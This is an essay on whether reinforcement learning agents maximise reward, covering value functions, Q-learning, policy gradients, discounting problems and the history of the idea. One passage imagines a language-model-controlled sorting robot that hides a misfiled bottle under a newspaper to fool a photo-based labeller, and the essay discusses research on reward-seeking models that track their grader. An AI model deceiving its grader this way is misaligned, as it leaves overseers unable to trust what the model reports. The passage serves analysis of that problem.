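# Is reward maximisation the right account of how learning agents choose actions?

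## What reinforcement learning is, and three claims about maximising reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying actions and getting a numerical score for the results. The system has to discover which actions score well, because nobody shows it the right ones, and the score may arrive long after the action that led to it. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots, and more recently to train large language models to write code and search for information. Psychologists and neuroscientists use its mathematics to describe how animals and people learn.

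People usually describe such a system as choosing its actions to get as much reward as possible. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the subject in its opening chapter as learning which actions to take in which situations "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The implications of this phrase are less clear than its place in the textbook suggests. The organisers of UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, held in May 2026, still listed the interpretation of "reward" among the field's foundational questions.

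### A robot that sorts rubbish

In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) describe training 23 robots to sort rubbish in three office buildings. Each waste station has trays for recycling, compost and landfill, and office workers regularly put things in the wrong one. Each robot, an arm on a mobile base, has to move the misplaced items to the right tray.

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. The textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes parts of a robot's own body, such as its motors, and, by stipulation, the process that computes the reward.

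The *state* is the situation the agent faces, which here is a camera picture plus a few readings of where the gripper is and where it is heading. The agent picks an *action* once a second, which moves the arm, moves the base or ends the attempt. Afterwards a person looks at an image and marks whether a misplaced item has reached the right tray. That mark is the *reward*, 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

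Theorists usually model such a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The camera image alone doesn't always contain enough information to serve as the state. A can held over the recycling tray earns a reward of 1 if it came out of landfill and 0 if the robot had just lifted it from recycling, but the image may look the same in both cases. Herzog and colleagues therefore gave the network a memory. With it, the robots sorted 84.35% of misplaced objects on a set of difficult test scenes, compared with 69.57% without it.

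An agent that looked only to the next reward would have no reason to reach for anything, since every step but the last earns 0. What counts is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a sort that succeeds on the fifth action adds $0.9^4$, about 0.66, to the return from the start of the attempt, and one that succeeds on the tenth adds $0.9^9$, about 0.39. The quicker sort has the higher return even though the label is 1 in both cases.

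A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. An *action value* is the return the agent can expect if it takes an action and then follows a given policy. In the rubbish robots, a neural network estimates action values, each of which can be read as the probability that the attempt will succeed. A search procedure then generates candidate movements and selects the one with the highest estimate. This is *model-free* learning, because the robots learn action values directly from experience. A *model-based* system would learn to predict what each movement does to the world and plan with those predictions.

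The action with the highest value may not bring the highest immediate reward. The textbook describes a simpler robot that collects empty cans, earning 1 for each and losing 3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Driving back to the charger earns nothing, but when the battery is low it may still have the highest value, because the robot can then collect more cans.

The same terms apply to language models. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) treats a language model as an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Each action is a stretch of reasoning followed by a search query, and the reward is a single score at the end of the attempt. An AI system's *grader* is the process that gives it such scores in training or testing.

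### What "the agent maximises reward" can mean

The statement that learning agents maximise reward can mean three things. The first, about specification, is that any goal someone might set an agent can be written as a reward, so that earning the highest return amounts to achieving the goal. Sutton's reward hypothesis is the best-known statement of this claim. The second, about learning, is that the training algorithm finds the policy with the highest return. The third, about motive, is that the trained agent acts in order to get reward, as a pupil may revise to get a good mark.

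The textbook definition of reinforcement learning establishes none of the three claims. Sutton and Barto explain in *Introduction* that the term names a problem, a family of methods for solving it and the field that studies both, and they say that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods causes many confusions. The problem is to maximise a numerical reward. How well a given method solves it, and what sort of agent the method produces, are separate questions.

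Of the three claims, only the one about specification holds for the rubbish robots. A reward of 1 for each correct sort expresses the goal of clean bins well enough. But training did not find the policy with the highest return. The robots still missed about one object in six, and their score had risen each time Herzog and colleagues added real-world data. The claim about motive fails because the network worked from camera pictures and gripper positions, while people did the labelling afterwards on a separate interface. The network therefore had no information from which to form a belief about who assigned the reward or how.

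The can-collecting robot can be an example of the reverse. In its simplest form, it distinguishes only two battery levels, high and low. It can search or wait when the battery is high, and search, wait or recharge when it is low. This gives six fixed policies, and a suitable algorithm with enough experience will find the best one. Suppose the best is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The finished policy is then a two-line table that earns the highest return but contains nothing about reward.

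Specification can fail for this robot too. Suppose that it visits two stations in turn, and that the office manager wants it to go round both in the same direction but does not mind whether that is clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose also that the reward is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, here the station and the direction taken there. The returns of the two acceptable policies then add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, because each total includes the clockwise and the anticlockwise reward of each station exactly once. So the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both of the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the manager picks.

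Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review a theorem to the same effect. In some finite environments, there are ways of dividing the policies into good and bad that no Markov reward can express. A reward that depended on the whole history could capture the manager's wish, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that such rewards are reasonable to learn from, which is that the number of possible histories grows very rapidly with their length.

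The claim about motive could hold alone for a rubbish robot controlled by a language model that has read about how the labelling works. The robot reasons that the labeller judges from a photograph, so it slides a misfiled bottle under a newspaper in order to get reward. If labellers tend to notice the newspaper, its return falls below that of an honest sorter. The manager's wish about the two stations still can't be expressed as a reward.

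Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this behaviour *reward-seeking*. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can also consistently earn high reward without representing its grader, in which case it is not reward-seeking.

Defenders of the textbook phrase sometimes adopt a weaker reading. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Sutton and Barto say that the agent need not reach the maximum, but "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This reading sensibly gives up the strong claim about learning, since few real systems reach the maximum. But "trying" still implies a motive. In the rubbish robots, the training algorithm pushes the reward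 up over months of practice, and it does not follow that the policy it produces is trying to do the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly distinguishes the criterion used in training from an objective that describes how the finished system behaves.

### Acting as if, and having the machinery

An agent can behave as if it maximised something without containing any process that does so. The classic defence of "as if" explanations is Friedman's (1953) economics essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. In a passage reprinted on Evonomics, Friedman considers the hypothesis that expert billiard players choose their shots by rapid calculation from the formulas of mechanics. He was confident in it because people who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be expert players, not because he believed that players do the calculations.

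Training is also a selection process, so the argument applies to learning agents too, with the same limit. It supports predictions about what a successful agent will do in situations like those in which it was selected, but not conclusions about how the agent produces that behaviour.

The textbook gives the example of a program that learns noughts and crosses. The program keeps a table with one number for each board position, its estimate of the chance of winning from there. It compares the positions that its possible moves would produce and usually picks the one with the highest number. Against a shortsighted opponent, it learns to set traps several moves deep. It does this without a model of the opponent and without searching through sequences of future moves, although anyone watching would say that it plans.

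The rubbish robots literally contain a maximiser, since their search procedure looks for the movement with the highest estimated action value. The procedure maximises the network's estimate, which the algorithm corrected earlier using reward. Engineers could instead have trained the robots by *policy gradient*, a family of learning rules that adjust the policy directly and make actions followed by above-average return more likely. The resulting network could simply output a movement without comparing alternatives. Two robots built in these different ways might make the same movements all day.

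Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay on the goals of trained systems, distinguishes being "optimised" from "optimising". Designers can optimise a bottle cap heavily for its purpose, but the cap itself optimises nothing. Evolution selected humans for replication, yet most humans care about other things. Mikulik also argues that reward cannot be the policy's objective, because the policy makes each decision without access to the reward, which the algorithm normally uses only between actions. This goes too far, because an agent that has a concept of reward can aim at a reward it will never observe, just as a student can aim at an exam mark that comes out weeks later. The argument does establish that an agent would have such an aim only if training produced it.

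Behaviour alone often doesn't show how an agent chooses its actions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, from reward alone and measured how close their choices came to those of several known decision rules. Networks rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an optimal planner, while those rewarded for one-step progress behaved most like a shortsighted rule that ranks actions by their immediate benefit. The reward therefore changed what the networks acted as if they were maximising. But the study compared only choices, and quite different inner processes could produce the same choices.

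The inner process starts to matter once conditions change. Mikulik imagines an agent that has learned to reach the exit in mazes where the exit door is always red, and then puts it in mazes with blue doors and red objects. It might find the door, break down, or navigate competently to the red objects, because training rewarded "reach the door" and "reach red things" equally. Getting reward can be another goal that fits the training. As Højmark and colleagues observe, a model that pursues the grader's judgement and one that pursues what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

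One remedy is to make the candidates conflict and see which one the agent follows. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. This definition does not require the agent to represent reward, whereas Højmark and colleagues require it to represent the grader or the reward process. The claim about motive therefore has a behavioural version and a mechanistic one, and an agent could satisfy the first without the second.

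Looking inside the system also has difficulties. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that radically different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, such as pursuing a piece of cheese, even within a single system. A goal may also depend partly on the agent's surroundings, in which case inspecting the agent's internals could not fully reveal it.

### The accounts in dispute

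Some writers on AI make the strongest version of the claim about motive, that sufficiently capable learners will come to pursue reward itself. Turner holds that reward shapes an agent's behaviour and values but does not generally become its goal. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk about natural minds, de Font-Reaulx (2026) distinguishes the signal that updates an agent from the target the agent pursues, and treats the signal as evidence about the target.

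In another family of views, choosing an action is a kind of inference in which the agent works out what to do from a model of what it expects or prefers to observe. The agent in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) is close to what these views describe, because it learns by reducing its prediction errors and receives no external reward.

Other accounts replace return with a different aim. Agents may keep their needs within bounds, settle for an outcome that is good enough, or keep their options open. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) develops the last idea with an agent that seeks access to many different states and reliable control over which it reaches. *Subjective functions* (2025) keeps maximisation but lets the agent choose the reward. The agent picks a goal state, gives itself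 a reward of 1 for reaching it, and learns a policy for getting there.

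## How the standard theory turns choosing an action into an optimisation problem

An agent that takes ten actions in a row, each from four options, has more than a million sequences to choose between, and the result of each step may be partly random. The standard theory avoids comparing these sequences by giving each action in each state a single number. An agent that always picks the action with the highest number gets the highest possible expected return.

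### State values, action values and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions and two functions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking that action in that state. The *state value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

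The return from any moment equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the moment after, or $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Values inherit this relation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Now suppose that from the next state on the agent will act as well as possible. Its value there is then the highest action value available, which gives the *Bellman optimality equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

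$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state comes next.

An agent might have a choice between taking a reward of 1 now and waiting one step to collect a reward of 2, with nothing following either reward. Waiting earns nothing immediately and leads to a state worth 2, so its value is $0 + \gamma \times 2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8 and the agent should wait. If $\gamma$ is 0.4, waiting is worth 0.8 and the agent should take the 1. The best choice changes at 0.5, where the two options are worth the same. The rewards are the same throughout, so the discount factor is part of the definition of the best policy.

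An agent can plan well by comparing single actions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof. A policy that always picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ takes the maximising action in every state, so its state values satisfy the optimality equation. The best achievable values satisfy the same equation. If the equation has only one solution, the two sets of values must be equal, and the policy is optimal.

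The equation has only one solution. If the largest gap between two guesses at the values is $D$, putting each guess into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma D$, because the rewards are the same for both and the discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies everything that differs. This step leaves a solution unchanged, so the gap between two solutions would still be $D$. Since $\gamma < 1$, that is possible only if $D$ is zero.

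Because the gap shrinks with each application, we can also compute the optimal values by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, a method called *value iteration*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the first guess is within the range of possible values, the error after $k$ rounds is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.9, a hundred rounds bring this bound below 0.0003. At 0.99, they guarantee only an error below 37, when values can range from 0 to 100.

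The guarantee weakens when the agent has only estimates of the optimal values. Belomestny and colleagues report that if every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, a policy that picks the highest estimate can fall short of the best return by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This is $20\varepsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $200\varepsilon$ when it is 0.99. An agent can therefore maximise its own estimates at every step, as the rubbish robots' search procedure does, and still fall far short of the best return.

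### Learning the values by trial and error

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and rewards. *Q-learning* needs only experience. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it got plus the discounted value of the best next action, and moves part of the way towards the latter:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

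The *learning rate* $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap that each update closes. Here are five attempts at the take-or-wait task, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and all estimates starting at zero:

| Attempt | What the agent does | Value of taking | Value of waiting | Value of collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | waits, collects | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | waits, collects | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
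| 4 | waits, collects | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.75 |
| 5 | takes | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.75 |

On the second attempt, the estimate for waiting stays at 0 because the estimate for the later state is still 0. Collecting then raises the later state's estimate to 1. On the third attempt, the estimate for waiting therefore rises to $0.5 \times (0.9 \times 1) = 0.45$. By the fourth, it is higher than the estimate for taking. If the agent keeps trying both, the estimates approach 1 for taking, 1.8 for waiting and 2 for collecting.

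The table depends on the agent having tried waiting. After the first attempt, the estimate for taking was 0.5 and the estimate for waiting was 0. If the agent had always picked the action with the highest estimate, it would have taken the 1 on every later attempt and never found out that waiting was better. Starting all the estimates at 2 would have prevented this, because the first try at taking would have lowered its estimate to 1.5 and left waiting with the highest estimate.

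To find the optimal values, a Q-learning agent must try every action in every reachable state infinitely often. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, tested what happens when it does not. On one grid with obstacles, a greedy learner, which always picked the action with the lowest estimated cost, got the values of all states right in none of 100 runs. A learner that followed an exploration plan 90% of the time got them right in every run. The greedy learner still found the best route from its starting point, and found it sooner. Trying an action raised its estimated cost, so untried actions had lower estimates and the learner explored without being instructed to.

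### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy gradient methods dispense with the maximum over actions. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return from the start of an attempt. The *gradient* of $J$ is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises it fastest. As Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, set it out, the policy gradient theorem states:

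$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t) \, Q^\pi(S_t, A_t) \right]$$

The factor $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the change to $\theta$ that makes the action just taken more likely. The rule multiplies this change by the action's value and averages the result over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows its policy.

In the take-or-wait task, suppose the agent waits with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its expected return is $(1-p) + 2\gamma p$, and the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(2\gamma - 1)$. At $p = 0.5$, the gradient is 0.2 for a discount factor of 0.9, so the rule makes waiting more likely. For a discount factor of 0.4 it is −0.05, so waiting becomes less likely. The gradient changes sign at a discount factor of 0.5, which is also where the best action changes.

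In practice the agent estimates the gradient from single attempts, usually after subtracting the average return, which is 1.4 here when $\gamma = 0.9$. Waiting returns 0.4 more than the average and taking returns 0.4 less, so after either kind of attempt the rule makes waiting more likely and taking less likely. Reward affects the policy only through the size and sign of these changes. The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal starts from this point.

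Policy gradient methods have a weaker guarantee than value iteration. Under suitable conditions the gradient shrinks to zero, but it can be zero at a policy that is not the best one. One of these conditions limits how sharply the policy may change as $\theta$ changes, and *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that standard neural networks rarely meet it. Many algorithms also add terms that favour random policies (entropy) or penalise large departures from an earlier policy (KL divergence), so they no longer optimise the return alone.

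The difficulty comes partly from searching over policies. Belomestny and colleagues explain that the same problem becomes linear if one instead chooses how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. In the example, if the agent waits in a share $x$ of attempts, the expected return is $1 - x + 2\gamma x$, which is a straight line in $x$. The best share is therefore either 0 or 1, unless the line is flat. Large tasks have far too many states to list, so engineers adjust network weights instead, and the problem is no longer linear.

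### What the theory assumes

Treating choice as this kind of optimisation requires seven assumptions, some of which follow from axioms about rational preference.

Reward has to be a single number, so if a robot should be both fast and safe, somebody must decide how much speed makes up for how much danger. Theorists can avoid part of this decision with a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises one return while keeping others above set levels.

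Rewards also have to add up over time, so that each counts the same whatever else the agent has received. This assumption fits poorly when the rewards are for a left shoe and a right shoe, since each is worth little without the other. Recording in the state which shoe the agent already has solves the problem, because the reward for the other shoe can then be higher.

The theory judges a risky action only by its expected return. Suppose an agent can take 1 now or wait one step for an even chance of 4 or nothing. Waiting brings 2 on average, so at a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 1.8, the same as if the 2 were certain. That is more than 1, but someone who needs 1 to eat today would reasonably take the 1 now.

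The discount factor is fixed, so each further step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion. An agent that prefers a reward of 2 after eleven steps to a reward of 1 after ten will therefore still prefer to wait once ten steps have passed. Other discounting schemes lack this consistency. If the weight of a reward after $d$ steps were $1/(1+1.5d)$, a form of hyperbolic discounting, the agent would plan to wait for the 2 when both rewards were far off, but would take the 1 when it became available, because the 2, still one step away, would be worth only 0.8.

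The state must contain all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A policy that looks only at the present state can then do as well as one that remembers the whole history. The rubbish robots' camera images did not meet this requirement.

The reward function has to come from outside the agent and stay fixed. If the agent could change the 2 in the example to 100, a theorist could model this as one more action, and that action would then be optimal under the Bellman equation. The mathematics doesn't distinguish changing the reward from doing the task, so the designer has to rule out such changes when setting up the problem.

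Learning also requires enough exploration, as the agent that never tried waiting showed. Value iteration does not require exploration, because it starts with the complete model.

### When discounting leaves no best policy, or the wrong one

Even a perfect optimiser can fail at its task because of the discount factor. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a corridor with six squares, numbered 0 to 5, and a goal at square 5. Each move incurs a penalty equal to the number of its starting square plus one. The agent starts at square 0, where moving left leaves it in place. Walking to the goal incurs a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 before discounting, and there are no penalties after that. If the agent keeps moving left instead, it incurs a penalty of 1 at every step for ever.

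Without discounting, pushing against the wall for ever has infinite cost, so the agent should walk to the goal. At a discount factor of 0.9, pushing for ever costs 10 and walking to the goal costs about 11.4, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. The same holds for every discount factor below about 0.916.

This is a failure of specification, because minimising discounted cost no longer leads the agent to the goal. Even an agent that learned perfectly would stay at the wall. Georgiev and colleagues prefer to stop counting costs at the goal and to use real costs, such as time or energy, without a discount. A discount factor close enough to 1 would also solve the corridor problem, but how close depends on the layout and the costs, which a learner does not know in advance.

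Some tasks, such as routing internet traffic and managing a warehouse's stock, go on indefinitely. Engineers commonly discount future rewards in these *continuing tasks* to keep the return finite. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that discounting in such tasks leaves many learners without a well-defined objective. Sutton, who is known for the reward hypothesis, co-wrote the paper.

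The argument depends on the theory defining an optimal policy as one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists when a table can hold a separate choice for each state. Large systems instead use *function approximation*, in which a network with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states chooses actions for all of them. The network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and then there may be no policy among those it can represent that does at least as well as the others from every state.

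Imagine a robot that alternates between two rooms for ever and cannot tell them apart, so it must follow the same rule in both. Turning left earns 3 in the first room and nothing in the second. Turning right earns nothing in the first and 2 in the second. At a discount factor of 0.5 the returns are:

| Policy | Return starting in the first room | Return starting in the second room | Average reward per step |
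|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

Neither policy is better from both rooms. Choosing at random does not help, because turning left more often raises the first return and lowers the second.

Naik and colleagues propose maximising the average reward per step, which gives every policy a single score. Always turning left has the highest score. They also show that averaging the discounted returns over the states, weighted by how often the agent visits them, ranks policies in the same order whatever the discount factor. For the robot that always turns left, the average of 4 and 2 is 3, and multiplying by $1 - \gamma$ gives its average reward per step, 1.5.

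One reply is to score each policy by its discounted return from the agent's starting state, as Belomestny and colleagues do. The robot should then turn left if it starts in the first room and right if it starts in the second. Naik and colleagues object that an agent may never return to its starting state, so the start of an endless task deserves no special weight. The objection is sensible, but it makes their result narrower than the title suggests. Discounting in continuing tasks lacks an objective only because the usual formulation doesn't specify how to weight the states.

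Common algorithms are not guaranteed to maximise average reward either. Naik and colleagues describe a task with one choice, repeated forever, between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. Q-learning chooses the 1 if the discount factor is small and the 2 if it is large enough. Raising the discount factor far enough makes the discounted and average criteria agree. In the two-room example, turning left becomes better from both rooms once the discount factor passes two thirds. But the threshold varies from task to task, and most algorithms become unstable as the discount factor approaches 1.

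Average reward has its own weakness because it ignores when rewards arrive within a repeating pattern. In *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, Schneckenreither (2020) compares a route with repeating rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 to one with 0, 2, 0, 2. Both average 1 per step, but the first gives its rewards sooner. Discounting separates them, but at a discount factor of 0.999 both have values of about 1,000 and differ by only about 1, which a learner with noisy estimates may miss. Schneckenreither's algorithm estimates the average separately and uses discounted values for what remains after subtracting it.

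### Updates that are not the gradient of anything

Q-learning belongs to a family of methods called *temporal-difference learning*, which correct each estimate using a later one. Barnard pointed out in 1993 that the update is not gradient descent, although it looks like it. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, and each of its steps moves downhill on some measure of error.

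If updates to two numbers follow the gradient of a smooth function, the effect of the first number on the second's update must equal the effect of the second on the first's. In the take-or-wait task, the update for waiting depends on the estimate for collecting, with a weight of 0.9, but the update for collecting does not depend on the estimate for waiting. These updates therefore do not follow the gradient of any smooth function, but they still approach exactly the right values.

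In *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) study a learner that estimates the values of a fixed policy as weighted sums of state features. Its average update differs from the gradient of a certain bowl-shaped error function, but the learner still makes progress because the update has the same component towards the bottom of the bowl as a downhill step of half the gradient.

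*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes each update as a gradient step towards a target that the algorithm holds fixed during the step and changes afterwards. With neural networks and other nonlinear approximations, the target can keep moving and the estimates may never settle. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) discusses an alternative, which is to choose an explicit error function and descend its true gradient. In all these cases the missing function is a measure of prediction error, so the results describe how an agent learns its values but do not show whether the resulting policy earns a high return.

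Nota and Thomas found a problem more directly related to reward, which is that most modern algorithms leave out one of the two discounts in the policy gradient theorem. The theorem discounts once inside the action value and again through a factor $\gamma^t$ that multiplies each step's term in the gradient. At a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^t$ gives a decision at step 500 less than 1% of the weight of the first decision. Algorithms that leave out $\gamma^t$ learn equally from early and late steps.

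Nota and Thomas show that the result need not be a gradient. In their example, the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly twice in a row. The update for the first choice is multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$ because the reward comes one step later. The update for the second choice should also be multiplied by $\gamma$, but the algorithms drop this factor. The two choices then affect each other's updates unequally whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, so the updates fail the test for a gradient.

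The shortened rule can even lead to the worst possible policy. In another of their examples, the agent has to use the same rule in every state, and the discount factor is 0:

- In the starting state, action A earns 1 and action B loses 1.
- In the next state, A loses 2 at once but leads to a gain of 100, while B gains 2 at once but leads to a loss of 100.

Always choosing A is right because it gives the better first reward and a total of 99. The full theorem gives the second state zero weight, while the shortened rule gives it full weight but counts only the immediate reward there. B's apparent advantage in the second state outweighs its disadvantage in the first, so training moves the agent towards always choosing B, for a total of −99. Nota and Thomas note that longer tasks can produce similar failures at discount factors of 0.99 or higher.

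They also found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library, omit the factor. Only one of the eight original papers mentioned this, and two gave an incorrect formula for the gradient. A third, on the algorithm SAC, stated that such methods optimise average reward instead, but the analysis it cited supports this only for a particular type of update in continuing tasks and under an extra condition.

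These findings count against the claim that training finds the policy with the highest return, and against the weaker idea that each update must increase some measure of return. The algorithms may still raise reward, since an update can increase it without moving in the direction of fastest increase. The proof also does not cover every complete algorithm. PPO, one of the eight, follows the gradient of a temporary objective calculated from a fixed batch of experience, and other algorithms reuse old experience or add entropy terms. Methods that omit the factor have worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question.

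## Where the idea of reward maximisation came from

Learning rules that respond to reward without maximising it are older than reinforcement learning. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had watched cats learn to escape from boxes, proposed the *law of effect* in 1911. When an animal makes several responses in the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", so the animal is more likely to repeat them. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. The law describes learning by trial and error, which Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, calls the basic principle of reinforcement learning.

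### Strengthening is not maximising

The law of effect describes how each consequence changes behaviour, but not what behaviour these changes eventually produce. Suppose a rat can press two levers. The left gives food on 60% of presses and the right on 40%, and the rat presses left with probability $p$. Each press that gives food moves $p$ a tenth of the way towards always pressing that lever, and each press without food moves it a tenth of the way towards always pressing the other.

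Whichever lever the rat presses, $p$ has a 60% chance of rising by $(1-p)/10$ and a 40% chance of falling by $p/10$. The expected rise and fall are equal when $p = 0.6$. On average, the rat gets food on $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 52%, of presses, although always pressing left would earn it food on 60%.

Suppose instead that a press without food changes nothing. Then $p$ keeps rising on average, and if the steps are small enough, the rat will almost certainly end up pressing only the left lever. Both rules are consistent with the law of effect, but only the second comes close to maximising reward. The psychologists Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller studied rules of this kind in the 1950s.

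Delayed reward was another problem. A rat would never set out for a food cup if it learned that going half-way earns nothing, and Watkins, who invented Q-learning, asks in lecture slides why it doesn't learn this.

The first learning machines followed the law of effect literally. Alan Turing's 1948 design for a "pleasure-pain system" made random choices where it had no settled action. Pain cancelled these choices and pleasure made them permanent. In his 1954 doctoral thesis, Marvin Minsky described an electrical network that learned from reinforcement. In the early 1960s Donald Michie made a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random, without calculating which move was best. After the game, the operator added or removed beads in the boxes used, depending on the result.

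### A number to maximise and a way to calculate it

The idea of maximising came from moral philosophy, economics and engineering. Utilitarian philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham treated pleasure and pain as quantities that could be added. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it maximised the expected value of a number called *utility*.

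Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, trace reward maximisation to this theory. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, add an intermediate step, in which Leonard Savage and others introduced states to describe the agent's situation when it decides. Reinforcement learning later added reward signals, from which an agent could learn by trial and error which states to prefer.

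Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with an agent's preferences and derived utility from them, so utility summarises what the agent wants and is not another thing it wants. Reinforcement learning reverses this order, with the designer supplying the reward first and training then producing the behaviour. Because reward is a signal from outside the agent, it makes sense to ask whether the agent wants it.

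Utility theory does not explain how to find the best sequence of actions. Engineers working on *optimal control* faced this problem in the 1950s, when they were designing controllers to minimise or maximise some measure of a system's behaviour over time. Bellman solved it with an equation that defines the value of each state in terms of the states that could follow. He called his methods *dynamic programming*. The simplest version started from the last decision and worked back to the first, an idea that Da Costa and colleagues credit to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 analysis of chess. Animals experience events from first to last, so dynamic programming did not look like a theory of learning.

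Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 came close to joining the two. It gave each board position a score and looked several moves ahead, on the assumption that it would pick the highest score and its opponent the lowest. It then adjusted its scoring formula to move the present position's score closer to the score found by looking ahead. Dynamic programming uses much the same operation, but Samuel and Bellman apparently did not know of each other's work. Samuel's program chose moves by maximising a score, but this idea seems to have come from Claude Shannon's proposal for a chess program, not from the law of effect.

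### Klopf's hedonistic neurons

The step from strengthening to maximising is clear in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Air Force in which Klopf (1972) proposed that every neuron is a hedonist. He started from an analogy between neurons in a brain and people in a society, adopted Aristotle's view that all actions aim at happiness, and equated a neuron's pleasure with excitation and its pain with inhibition.

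Klopf applied the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on *operant conditioning* (learning from the consequences of one's actions) to a single cell. In his mechanism, if a neuron fires and further excitation follows within about a second, the excitatory connections that made it fire grow stronger. If inhibition follows, the inhibitory connections active at the time grow stronger instead.

So far this is the law of effect on a small scale. Klopf then concluded that, over time, the mechanism would make the neuron tend to maximise the excitation it received and minimise the inhibition. He called a system that seeks a maximum a *heterostat*. He had moved from the claim that reward strengthens behaviour to the claim that the agent maximises reward. He did not prove that the first leads to the second, and the rat that settles at 60% shows why he needed to. He also acknowledged that a neuron generally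 could not reach the maximum as he first defined it.

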